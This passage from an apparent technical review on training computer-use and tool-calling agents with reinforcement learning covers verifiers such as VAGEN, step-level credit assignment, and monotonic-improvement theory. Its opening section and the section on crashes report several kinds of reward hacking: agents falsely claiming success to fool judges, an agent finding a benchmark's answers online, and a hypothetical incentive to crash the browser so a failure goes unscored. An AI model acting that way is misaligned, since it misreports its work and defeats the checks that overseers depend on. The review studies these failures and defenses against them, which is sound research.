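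Lù and colleagues found mistakes of this type. In a workplace task, an agent tried several times to apply a filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. In a shopping task, an agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge recorded a purchase. These agents weren't training against the judge, so the examples show only that it makes mistakes that training could exploit.

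Agents can also hack a final score when the check itself is accurate. Cao and colleagues' research agent, for example, found the benchmark's answers online. Agents can game a learned critic too, as Choudhury's did. Zheng and colleagues consider step rewards more prone to gaming than final scores, which is plausible when a program gives the final score but less so when a model does.

The usual defense is to keep the agent's claims from influencing the judge. Yang and colleagues delete the claims, while other developers instruct the judge to disregard them. This removes the easiest way to fool the judge, but an agent can still learn to end on a screen that looks like success.

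### Going back to check

A screenshot shows what the interface displays, but the evidence of whether a task succeeded may be in a saved file, a setting or a background process. For example, the last page of a jacket exchange may show "Thank you" but not the jacket's size. Cui and colleagues point out that even a person often couldn't judge such a rollout from its screenshots. Their verifier, VAGEN, is an agent that can return to the environment after the rollout and check for the missing evidence.

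First, a language model condenses the record of the rollout. It keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did, and discards the agent's plans and self-assessment. The verifier then works from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

1. It reads the instruction, the condensed record and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if these settle the matter.
2. If they don't, it picks earlier screenshots to examine.
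3. If it is still unsure, it investigates the environment by running shell commands or Python code, or by clicking through the interface. On a phone, only the interface is available.

For the jacket, the third stage could be as simple as opening the order history and reading the exchange request. Cui and colleagues argue that verification works because checking a task is usually easier than doing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9 percent of the OSWorld-Verified tasks in an average of 28.5 steps. As a verifier, it agreed with the official programs 83.1 percent of the time, in an average of 17.4 steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the verifier's advantage, since answering "success" every time would have agreed with the programs in 55.9 percent of cases.

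VAGEN beat every passive judge when measured against the paper's corrected human labels. All methods in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. ProRe, an earlier interactive verifier, has one model plan the checks and another carry them out.

| Judge | What it uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5's rollouts: precision / recall (%) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's rollouts: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
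| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 85.7 / 72.8 | 68.4 / 52.9 |
| WebRL | Last screenshot, all actions | 91.6 / 77.2 | 76.6 / 56.2 |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 87.1 / 88.2 | 76.6 / 79.4 |
| ProRe | Checks in the environment | 90.0 / 90.8 | 80.2 / 81.7 |
| VAGEN | Record, then checks in the environment | 94.0 / 95.2 | 88.5 / 90.1 |

Every judge was less precise on UI-TARS-1.5-7B's rollouts, as the arithmetic predicts for an agent that succeeds less often. VAGEN lost the least.

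Removing the tools for acting in the environment lowered VAGEN's agreement with the official programs from 83.1 to 78.5 percent, about the same as ZeroGUI's 77.2. Hidden state may not explain the whole difference. When the Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes by cause, only one occurred because the screenshots lacked the necessary evidence, in that case the size of a compressed image file. Faulty reasoning caused 19 and misread screenshots caused 16. Reading a setting with a shell command also avoids interpreting a picture of it, so returning to the environment to check probably helps with visible evidence as well.

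VAGEN examined about 12 screenshots per verdict, compared with ZeroGUI's 14, because it selected which ones to open. But its 17 steps run one after another and occupy the desktop throughout. For an agent that takes 28 steps per task, this makes each rollout about 60 percent longer.

More accurate judges seem to have produced better agents in training. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, changing only the judge. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent with VAGEN as the judge and to 30.5 percent with ProRe. The gap between the two is about 14 tasks, which is not far outside sampling error. The ranking across all the judges is more persuasive, because the success of the agents roughly followed the accuracy of the judges used to train them, with ZeroGUI's judge also producing better agents than DigiRL's or WebRL's.

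SmartSnap, a 2025 system, trains a single agent to do a task and gather evidence that the task is done. Cui and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the agent learns both abilities together, so a developer can't attach SmartSnap's verifier to another agent.

### Training the verifier

Interactive checking needs a capable verifier. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran VAGEN with a 4-billion-parameter model on desktop, phone and web rollouts. Its verdicts matched those of the official programs only 64.0 percent of the time on average, slightly less than ZeroGUI's passive judge with the same model (65.2 percent). In their own system, one model decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model does the clicking. With prompting alone, agreement was between 68 and 70 percent whether the deciding model was the same 4-billion-parameter model, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4.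 They say this is because nobody can tell from the task description which check will turn up evidence.

They therefore trained the small model by reinforcement learning, which raises a difficulty that training an ordinary agent doesn't. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting state, but a verifier starts from wherever the agent happened to stop. Replaying the agent's actions may not recreate that state, and the first check may change it. (Cui and colleagues worry less about the second problem. They improved VAGEN's accuracy by checking the same desktop several times and taking a majority vote, since most checks only read.) Wang and colleagues allow one verification per final state and compare its reward with those of other verifications in the batch:

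| Verdict | Without checking the environment | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Under this schedule, a check that always leads to the right answer is worth making only when a verdict from the screenshots alone has less than about an 82 percent chance of being right.

After training, the small model agreed with the programs 74.1 percent of the time. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 came mainly from phone tasks, where it reached 77.5 percent agreement compared with 64.0 percent for GPT-5.4. On desktop tasks the two were nearly equal, at 82.0 and 81.9 percent. The small model's agreement on web tasks remained poor, at 62.8 percent, though some of the disagreement may come from errors in the programs, which sometimes reject real successes.

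Rewards from the trained verifier improved the agent slightly. Wang and colleagues gave the agent four attempts at each of 280 tasks and counted the tasks it solved at least once. It solved 43.9 percent before training, 45.4 percent after training with ZeroGUI's judge and 47.1 percent after training with the new verifier, which is five more tasks than with ZeroGUI's judge. During the agent's training, the verifier tried to check the environment in only about 4 percent of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards still came from reading the record.

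### Crashes, blocked pages and sold-out jackets

An agent can fail a task without doing anything wrong. For example, the jacket it was asked to buy may be sold out in the right size, or the shop's website may require visitors to prove they are human. Rosset and colleagues therefore give each rollout two scores. One measures whether the user got what they wanted, and the other measures how well the agent worked given what the environment allowed. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password fails on the first score and gets full marks on the second.

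On live websites, the score for how well an agent worked can differ a lot from the score for whether it achieved the user's goal. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, a GPT-5 agent worked well in 63.5 percent of rollouts but achieved the goal in only 39.9 percent. Some of the gap comes from rollouts that fell just short of the goal, because the score for the agent's work allows partial credit.

Training systems deal with such failures in several ways, and none of them is clean:

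- They can repair the environment, as OSGym does when a desktop crashes. Lù and colleagues replaced a search engine that blocked automated browsers, and went without two rollouts that kept timing out despite restarts.
- They can count the failure against the agent. OpenWebRL gives a positive reward for a correctly formatted success, a negative one when repeated format errors end the rollout, and zero for everything else. A dead website therefore earns the same zero as a wrong choice.
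- They can avoid unstable environments. Recreated websites don't change overnight. Cui and colleagues left out the OSWorld tasks that use Google Drive, and Wang and colleagues left out every task that needs network access.

Wang and colleagues tested verifiers only on rollouts whose outcome stayed the same in six replays, so their accuracy figures apply to stable conditions. The same verifiers may do worse on live websites.

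If breakdowns happen at random, scoring them as failures only adds noise, like a judge's random mistakes. Breakdowns that the agent can cause are harder to handle. Suppose the developer drops crashed rollouts from their groups to avoid blaming the agent for them. A failed exchange in a group with two successes gets −0.58, while a crashed one gets no score, so an agent heading for failure does better by crashing the browser.

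## Does step-level credit beat one score spread evenly?

Papers usually report better results for methods that assign credit to individual turns than for GRPO, which gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage. But most of these methods also add something else to training, such as a judge's opinions, the right answer or extra rollouts. To isolate the effect of finer credit, an experiment has to keep the rest of the training the same.

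Four experiments try to compare step-level credit with one score spread evenly. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) moved the credit for one final score from turn to turn. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) rewarded single tool calls by an airline's customer service agent. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rate every turn in a simulated environment. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained the search system M-ASK with and without rewards for single turns.

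| Experiment | Agent and test | One score (%) | Credit by turn (%) | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, shop service | 56.3 | 51.0 | Total amount of credit |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, airline service | 68.0 | 54.0 | Learning rate, number of updates |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multi-turn function calls | 35.6 | 33.0 | No final score, no baseline |
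| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop questions | 28.5 | 43.7 | Extra answers scored during training |

The single score does better in three of the four rows, but no row isolates the effect of finer credit because of the differences listed in the last column.

### Moving the same credit to other turns

Zhou and colleagues used the retail tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls functions that look up or change a shop's records. Some of the tasks are exchanges much like the jacket one. For each of five random seeds, Qwen3-14B made one batch of 48 rollouts. The researchers then trained several copies of the model on that same batch, changing only the reward or the way they divided it. They measured what share of the required database changes each copy made on new tasks:

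| Training signal | Required changes made (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2 |
| Success or failure, same credit for every turn | 48.4 |
| Partial credit for the result, same credit for every turn | 56.3 |
| Partial credit, given to the turns that changed the database | 51.0 |
| Partial credit, given to random turns (four seeds) | 51.3 |

Over four seeds, crediting the turns that made visible progress scored 5.3 points lower than spreading one score evenly across turns, and crediting random turns scored 5.2 points lower. The full success rate was also lower with credit on the progress turns, at 34.0 percent compared with 40.3 percent for the even spread.

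Their explanation is that in 98 percent of rollouts, the checker registered progress on only one turn, the one that changed the database. But a successful rollout needed five to eight tool calls in sequence, and most of these only looked up information such as the customer's account, the order or the replacement product. The agent couldn't skip these lookups because they return identifiers that the final call requires, and 72 of 76 such identifiers appeared nowhere in the customer's request.

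Suppose an agent successfully exchanges a jacket in 30 turns, and the attempt has an advantage of +1.73. GRPO gives +1.73 to every turn. A method that credits visible progress gives +1.73 to the confirmation and nothing to the login, the search or the choice of size. Moving the +1.73 to a random turn leaves just as many necessary turns without credit. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that coverage, the share of necessary turns that receive credit, matters more than which turns receive it.

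One experiment used an artificial task with an adjustable share of necessary steps that the checker scores separately. Targeted credit beat an even spread only once that share reached about 80 percent. In the retail tasks, it is about 15 percent. A checker that compares database states can't do much better, because a lookup doesn't change the state. OSWorld, WebArena and SWE-Bench check only the final result, so their checkers give no separate signal for earlier turns either.

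The 80 percent threshold is less certain than the retail result. When the researchers added the correct labels for the lookups to a real model's training, a larger share of steps could be judged, but targeted credit still did no better than the even spread. The predicted reversal has so far appeared only in the artificial task.

Concentrating credit also hurt performance on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a checker runs after every turn and registers about two of the five or six necessary steps. Over eight seeds, concentrating credit on those steps scored 3.6 points lower than spreading it evenly, and concentrating it on random turns scored 3.4 points lower. With ToolACE-2-8B, a model from a different family, the deficit averaged 4.8 points and appeared in 29 of 32 seeds. Weaker models showed no effect on the retail tasks, which they rarely completed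 however credit was assigned.

A further experiment with ToolACE-2-8B shows how much of this comes from coverage. In the main comparison, the even spread hands out far more credit in total, 30 times as much in a 30-turn exchange. A cap on the size of the gradient kept the updates on the retail tasks equally large, but the totals still differed. Zhou and colleagues therefore fixed the total and varied the number of turns that shared it, using 20 seeds:

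| Turns sharing the same total | Difference from sharing it among all turns (points) |
|---|---|
| The one turn with the most visible progress | −4.8 |
| About three turns that the checker registers | −1.7 |
| About three random turns | −0.3 |
| Every tool call (five or six) | +1.0 |

Putting all the credit on one turn clearly hurt. The other three differences are small enough to be chance. Crediting the checker's three turns scored 5.0 points below ordinary GRPO. Sharing a fixed total among all turns also scored 3.3 points below GRPO, so about two thirds of the 5.0-point deficit came from having less credit overall. Doubling the learning rate for the checker's three turns roughly halved their deficit.

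The evidence that targeting doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence against concentration. On the retail tasks, the 95 percent interval for the difference between random and progress turns runs from −7 to +10 points, so targeting could still have a useful benefit. The interval on BFCL is narrower, within about 3 points of zero.

All these comparisons also stop after a single policy update, because from the second update onward each copy would collect its own rollouts. One update is a poor guide to a full run. In this experiment, training on success or failure made the agent worse in four of five seeds, whereas ComputerRL raised its agent's success rate on OSWorld by ten points over a full round of training with rewards for success alone. Evaluation was also noisy. Retesting four of the trained copies changed their scores by between −4 and +16 points. The researchers handled this properly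 by testing the competing versions together, but the noise makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

The scheme that failed is also cruder than most methods in use, because it credits a turn only with the progress recorded on that turn. When Zhou and colleagues credited each turn with all the progress still to come, as a critic or a sum of later rewards would, the lookups shared the credit for the exchange they made possible. Over five seeds, the agent scored 2.5 points higher this way than with an even spread, a difference that could be due to chance.

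### Sensible rewards that did worse

Modecrua and colleagues scored each tool call against the list of correct calls that comes with every task in Tau-Bench's airline domain. They gave a call 1 if it matched the list exactly, between 0.5 and 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database, with small penalties for errors and repeated calls. After training with these rewards, the 30-billion-parameter agent completed 54 percent of attempts on a separate set of 50 tasks, down from 58 percent before training. An agent trained on the final result alone completed 68 percent.

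One fault was in how the training code combined the rewards. It compared each turn's reward with those of the other rollouts at the same turn, giving a turn advantage, then added the advantage for the final result. Most rollouts make lookups at much the same points, so a reward of 0.3 hardly stands out, and the average turn advantage for a lookup was +0.05. In a failed rollout, the advantage for the result was typically about −0.87:

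$$+0.05 - 0.87 = -0.82$$

The reported average for lookups is −0.65 after adding the result, so the update discouraged lookups even though the reward was meant to encourage them.

But this sign error can't explain much of the 14-point gap. Under plain GRPO, a lookup in a failed rollout gets the full −0.87. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5 percent of the gap to the error and 25 percent to wasted training signal. With the final score alone, 86 percent of the signal fell on turns where the agent made, or nearly made, a correct call. With turn rewards, that share was 48 percent, and 27 percent of the signal went to lookups and unlisted database changes.

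They attribute the remaining 70 percent to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run with the final score. These shares are estimates, because no reported run changed the learning rate alone. The run with the final score was also shorter, at 60 updates compared with 187 for the run with turn rewards. Another final-score run, using plain GRPO, reached only 54 percent after 480 updates. Two runs without turn rewards therefore differed by as much as the runs with and without them, so the 14-point difference is weak evidence about credit assignment.

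The researchers then adjusted the rewards to fit the data, a procedure they call Iterative Reward Calibration:

1. Collect rollouts and sort the tool calls into categories, such as exact matches and lookups.
2. Measure how strongly each category is associated with success.
3. Set each category's reward in proportion to that association, or to zero if it is negligible.
4. Compute the advantages and check that each category's average has the intended sign. If not, adjust and repeat.

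Lookups were almost equally common in successes and failures (50.1 and 50.0 percent), so their reward was cut from 0.3 to zero. The reward for other database changes fell from 0.1 to −0.1. A new formula also discounted later rewards and reduced the separate weight of the final result to 0.3.

Calibration brought the larger agent to 69.5 percent, 1.5 points higher than with the final score alone, a difference of three attempts out of 200. A 4-billion-parameter agent reached 66.7 percent with calibration, compared with 64.6 percent with the final score alone, but that was the best of the calibrated version's reported results, which went as low as 59.1 percent. Even with a list of correct calls for every task, turn rewards helped only slightly, if at all, here.

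The calibration measures association with success rather than usefulness. A lookup that every attempt needs will be about as common in failures as in successes, so it gets zero reward. This does little harm because the formula also credits a turn with the rewards that follow it.

Tang and colleagues tested a simpler design. In their system, an 8-billion-parameter model invents the tasks, plays the user, makes up the tools' responses and scores the result. For one experiment, it also rated every turn. The training code converted each rating $r$ into an advantage and used this in place of the advantage for the whole rollout:

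$$A = \begin{cases}(r+1)/2 & r \ge 0\\ (r-1)/2 & r < 0\end{cases}$$

A turn with a neutral rating of 0 gets +0.5. Since nothing subtracts the average, training reinforces every acceptable turn, whether or not the rollout went better than others.

On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the agent scored 32.1 percent before training, 35.6 percent after training with one score per rollout, and 33.0 percent after training with turn ratings. The gain with turn ratings was 0.9 points, compared with 3.5 with one score per rollout, though 33.0 lies within the 95 percent interval around 35.6 (32.4 to 39.0). On one set of single-turn tasks, the agent trained with turn ratings scored slightly higher, 81.9 percent compared with 81.4. Tang and colleagues call the design naive because the advantages don't average to zero. The result suggests that dropping both the baseline and the final score is risky, but it is weak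 evidence about turn rewards that keep them.

### Scoring a tentative answer after every turn

The strongest result in favor of turn rewards comes from M-ASK, a system in which one 7-billion-parameter model plays five roles to answer a research question. One drafts an answer from memory, another decides what to search for, a third summarizes the results, a fourth updates a list of findings, and a fifth answers the question from that list.

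During training, the answering role gives a tentative answer $a_t$ after every turn. The three roles that search, summarize and update all receive the improvement over the previous answer, measured against the right answer $y$:

$$r_t = F_1(a_t, y) - F_1(a_{t-1}, y)$$

In the question about the jacket maker's headquarters, a turn earns +1 if opening the company's website changes the agent's tentative answer from "Milan" to "Porto", the correct city. If reading the article about the new office then changes the answer to "Lisbon", that turn earns −1. These rewards add up to the final answer's score minus the initial draft's score. Apart from discounting, this is potential-based shaping, with the tentative answer's score as the potential.

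Without the turn rewards, all five roles learned only from the final answer's score. The average fell by 3.9 points, from 58.6 to 54.7, on questions that one fact can answer, and by 15.2 points on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. One would expect this pattern if a single score becomes less useful as the number of turns grows.

The 15 points probably overstate the benefit of finer credit. Chen and colleagues also trained Search-R1, a single agent with only a final score, and it averaged 35.6 on the multi-hop questions, while M-ASK without turn rewards averaged 28.5. Some of M-ASK's loss therefore seems to come from the difficulty of training five roles on one shared score, which a single agent doesn't face. The complete system beat Search-R1 by 8 points, but the two differ in architecture as well as reward. The ablation that removed turn rewards also removed the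 drafting role's own score and the answering role's practice after every turn.

Two more results come from Zhang's survey of credit assignment. CARL updates the model only on actions where the policy was most uncertain, and it matched the full-update version with 72 percent fewer gradient updates. In CARL's tasks, concentrating updates on selected turns did no harm, unlike in the coverage experiments. TARL has a language model judge each turn and reports a gain of more than 6 percent on τ-bench, the benchmark family that includes the retail and airline tasks. But TARL also added mathematics problems to the training, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed to the gain.

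### What it means for a turn to cause success

Higher scores don't prove that a method credited the right turns. Zhang gives a precise meaning to the question of whether it did. Restore the exact state before a turn, try the agent's action and an alternative, let the same policy finish both attempts, and have the same verifier score them. The credit for action $a$ is the expected difference in reward:

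$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{state restored},\, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{state restored},\, a'], \qquad a' \sim q$$

Here $q$ is the chosen distribution of alternatives. Zhang proves that the average difference over such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Suppose a developer restores the shop and the browser to the order list, then runs 100 attempts that search for "jacket" and 100 that page through by hand. If 50 of the first group and 5 of the second succeed, the credit for searching is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

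That number depends on which alternative the turn is compared with and which policy finishes the attempts. The credit would be zero if the alternative were sorting the list by product name and sorting worked equally well, or if the policy always picked medium. No turn has a single true credit, so two methods can give the same turn different credit and both be correct.

Records of past rollouts can't always replace these experiments. Recordings of shop employees make Zhang's example of two worlds with identical records concrete. Suppose half of the customers are members, which the employees can see but the recordings don't show. Employees always use the express form for members and the standard form for everyone else, and every exchange succeeds. What would have happened with the other form is unknown, and at least two possibilities fit the recordings:

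| Customer | Form used | Result | Other form, first world | Other form, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Express | Success | Fails | Succeeds |
| Non-member | Standard | Success | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first world, members need the express form to succeed and it works for everyone, so using it raises the chance of success by 0.5 on average. In the second, the form doesn't help members and fails for non-members, so using it lowers the average chance by 0.5. The recordings therefore aren't enough to determine even the sign of the credit.

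Recordings support a causal conclusion only if we know that nothing hidden influenced both the action and the result, and if each action had some chance of occurring in each state. A model's guess about what would have happened is weaker evidence, and critics' predictions and judges' scores are weaker still unless someone has checked them against real continuations. By this standard, most of the credit agents train on is a proxy, though it can still help training, as DigiRL's critic and M-ASK's tentative answers did.

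Zhou and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require restoring states. A developer who claims that a method credits the right turns should also train with the same credit moved to random turns. If the gain remains, it came from something else, such as a larger effective learning rate.

### What papers leave out

Few papers report enough to separate these explanations. Zhang and a second researcher examined 42 papers on credit assignment for language models in full:

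| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole rollout | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for all methods | 19 |
| A measured cost for the credit method | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers have an ablation, but fewer than half fully matched the budgets, and only a quarter repeated the training. This is a serious weakness for gaps of four or five points, like many of those reported for step rewards. However, the papers aren't a random sample, and a missing figure doesn't mean that the method fails.

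Matching the number of rollouts isn't enough either, because a judge, a critic or extra continuations also use computation. A fair baseline would use the same total computation to run more rollouts with plain GRPO. Zhang found no systematic study comparing finer credit with more rollouts at equal computation, and conjectures that finer credit helps more as tasks get longer.

### How much data a final score needs

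*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward theoretically, using stored rollouts whose total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. With process supervision, the learner sees every step's reward, and with outcome supervision only the total. The paper shows that a learner who sees only totals can still recover usable step rewards. The learner picks the reward function whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals, then passes these estimates to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

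If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected reward under the estimates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is, up to a constant, at most

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rollouts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage of a different kind from that in the retail experiment. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

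Polynomial factors can still require many more rollouts. If the number of steps doubles, keeping this bound constant takes eight times as many. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a simple case to find the minimum amount of data that outcome supervision requires. At every step, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which earns more, and at the end it sees only success or failure. The chance of success is the average of the step rewards.

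A final score contains information about which actions were better, but extracting it can take thousands of times as much data as using step rewards. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two possible actions at each. The better action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the recorded agent chose at random. With step rewards, one rollout reveals the better action at every step. With only the final result, the better action at a given step raises the chance of success by 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. The difference in success rates between the two actions has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rollouts, so it takes about 3,600 rollouts to make the effect twice its standard error.

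The coverage assumption is also hard for language model agents to satisfy. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 30 actions, the complete rollout becomes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely. Jia and colleagues avoid this factor by comparing the probabilities of states and actions instead of complete rollouts, which helps when many rollouts pass through the same state. But an agent's state is its whole context, so each final state belongs to only one rollout and the change no longer helps. The same problem affects process supervision, so outcome and process supervision remain comparable, but the guarantee becomes weak for both.

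The theorem differs from the jacket exchange in a more important way. The customer's true reward is 0 for the first 29 turns and 0 or 1 for the last, so seeing the true reward at every step would add no information beyond the final score. A judge or a critic instead estimates how much each turn changed the chance of success.

Another of Jia and colleagues' results does apply to such estimates. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. The advantages in a rollout add up, on average, to the new policy's expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy used to compute them. Subtracting that constant doesn't change which policy is best. Using predicted success itself (a Q-function) as the step reward can lead to the wrong policy, because the agent can collect it repeatedly, like the bonus for reopening the order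 page.

When the agent collects its own rollouts, final scores can be much worse than step-level scores. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from final scores. The number of rollouts it needs is proportional to $H^3$ and to a measure of how varied the reachable states and actions are. The algorithm has to estimate the rewards and the value function together, because fitting the rewards first can leave it stuck where it gathers no useful data.

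They also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. The number of rollouts needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with only the final score. This shows that a final score is not always nearly as good as step rewards, though whether realistic agent tasks resemble this construction is unknown.

### New information or redistribution

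Most of the credible gains from finer credit come from methods that use information beyond a rollout's final score. SWEET-RL provides the clearest comparison because it varied the critic's inputs, and the critic helped only when those inputs included the reference code. TRACE, which beat GRPO by about six points, and M-ASK both use the correct answer after every turn.

The information for step-level credit doesn't have to come from new labels. Self-Credit lost its lead without the step that checks the agent's citations against other rollouts. GACA also did worse when its weights were assigned to random turns. These results count against the broader claim that targeting hardly matters. Each comes from a single benchmark, but they cover full training runs rather than one update.

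Information alone isn't enough, however. Modecrua and colleagues had the correct tool calls and gained almost nothing, and Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from IGPO's information gain with Qwen3-8B. Information and redistribution can also be combined. M-ASK's search rewards add up to the final score minus a starting value, so it redistributes one score, but it measures progress after every turn to decide where that score goes. The retail experiment also redistributed a score, but its measurement missed every lookup.

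New information therefore explains the gains better than redistribution does, provided it reaches the turns that produced the result. That information can also be included in the final score. In the retail experiment, a score that gave partial credit for the result, spread evenly across turns, beat a success-or-failure score by 7.9 points. A version with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 7.6 of those points, without anyone having to decide which turn deserved the credit.

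## When is an update guaranteed to improve the agent?

Better credit assignment can improve the direction of an update, but a step in a good direction can still go too far and leave the agent worse than before. Training would be easier to manage if every update left the expected reward at least as high as it was. Researchers call this property monotonic improvement. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, and training produces the policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2$ and so on, it means that $J(\pi_0) \le J(\pi_1) \le J(\pi_2) \le \dots$

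### The performance difference identity

Most of the theory starts from a result that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved as a lemma. For an old policy $\pi$ and any new policy $\pi'$, without discounting,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose we score each action the new policy takes by how much better it is than what the old policy would do on average from the same state. The total of these scores, averaged over the new policy's rollouts, is exactly the new policy's expected reward minus the old policy's.

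The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage is its average temporal-difference error. Over a rollout, these errors add up to the final reward minus $V_\pi(s_0)$. Averaged over the new policy's rollouts, the final reward is $J(\pi')$ and $V_\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$, so the expected sum of the advantages is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$.

An update can't lower the expected reward if the new policy's choices have an average advantage of at least zero in every state. Practical updates rarely meet this condition, because the advantages are estimates and one set of parameters controls the agent's behavior in all states.

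### A prediction from old data

The identity requires rollouts from the new policy, which doesn't exist until after the update. Training therefore uses a surrogate objective, which keeps the states that the old policy visited and only reweights the actions:

$$L(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

PPO and GRPO both maximize clipped versions of this surrogate. At the old policy, its value is zero and its gradient equals the true policy gradient, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the expected reward. But the surrogate does not account for the new policy visiting different states.

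Suppose the old policy searches the order list in 10 percent of jacket exchanges and succeeds in 90 percent of those. When it pages through the list by hand, it succeeds half the time. An update makes searching much more common, but also damages the agent's behavior on the search results page. Few of the old rollouts reached that page, so the surrogate hardly registers the damage:

| | Old policy | After a large update | After a step one tenth as large |
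|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the list (%) | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Succeeds after searching (%) | 90 | 40 | 85 |
| Succeeds after paging by hand (%) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Success predicted by the surrogate (%) | 54 | 81 | 56.7 |
| Actual success (%) | 54 | 41 | 56.3 |

The surrogate's error is how much more often the agent reaches the page multiplied by how much worse it does there. Making the step ten times smaller therefore makes the error a hundred times smaller, but the predicted gain only ten times smaller. All the guarantees in this area depend on keeping the step small enough for the gain to exceed the error.

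### Conservative steps and trust regions

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy that seems better and mixes it into the old one. The agent follows the better policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. The guaranteed gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the penalty for visiting different states grows roughly with $\alpha^2$, so some small value always gives an improvement. If the better policy has an average advantage of $\bar A$ on the old policy's states, and the largest possible reward is $R$, then

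$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\bar A}{4R} \quad\text{guarantees a gain of at least}\quad \frac{\bar A^2}{8R}$$

With $\bar A = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would follow the better policy once in 4,000 steps, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125.

Mixing policies in this way is unwieldy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy by measuring how far it is from the old one. Their measure is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy's choices into the other's. If $\alpha$ is now the largest total variation in any state, and $\epsilon$ the largest possible advantage in absolute value, then

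$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + L(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$ when $\pi' = \pi$, so choosing the $\pi'$ that maximizes it guarantees $J(\pi') \geq J(\pi)$. Repeating this step produces a sequence of policies that never gets worse.

The proof assumes exact advantages, and Schulman and colleagues found that the steps it allows would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average divergence over the states the agent visited, which they call a heuristic. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that such a limit restricts how much worse an update can make the policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the update will improve it.

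The discounted bound also fails for a typical language model, because the final score should count fully regardless of how many tokens come before it. This requires $\gamma = 1$, which makes the penalty infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the guarantee allows a total variation of at most $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$. This limit is 0.13 percent at $\gamma = 0.99$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$, which rules out any change to the policy.

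### How length spoils the guarantee

A bound for undiscounted tasks has to depend instead on the number of tokens, $T$. For an agent, $T$ counts only the tokens the model writes, because the shop responds to a given click the same way no matter which policy made it.

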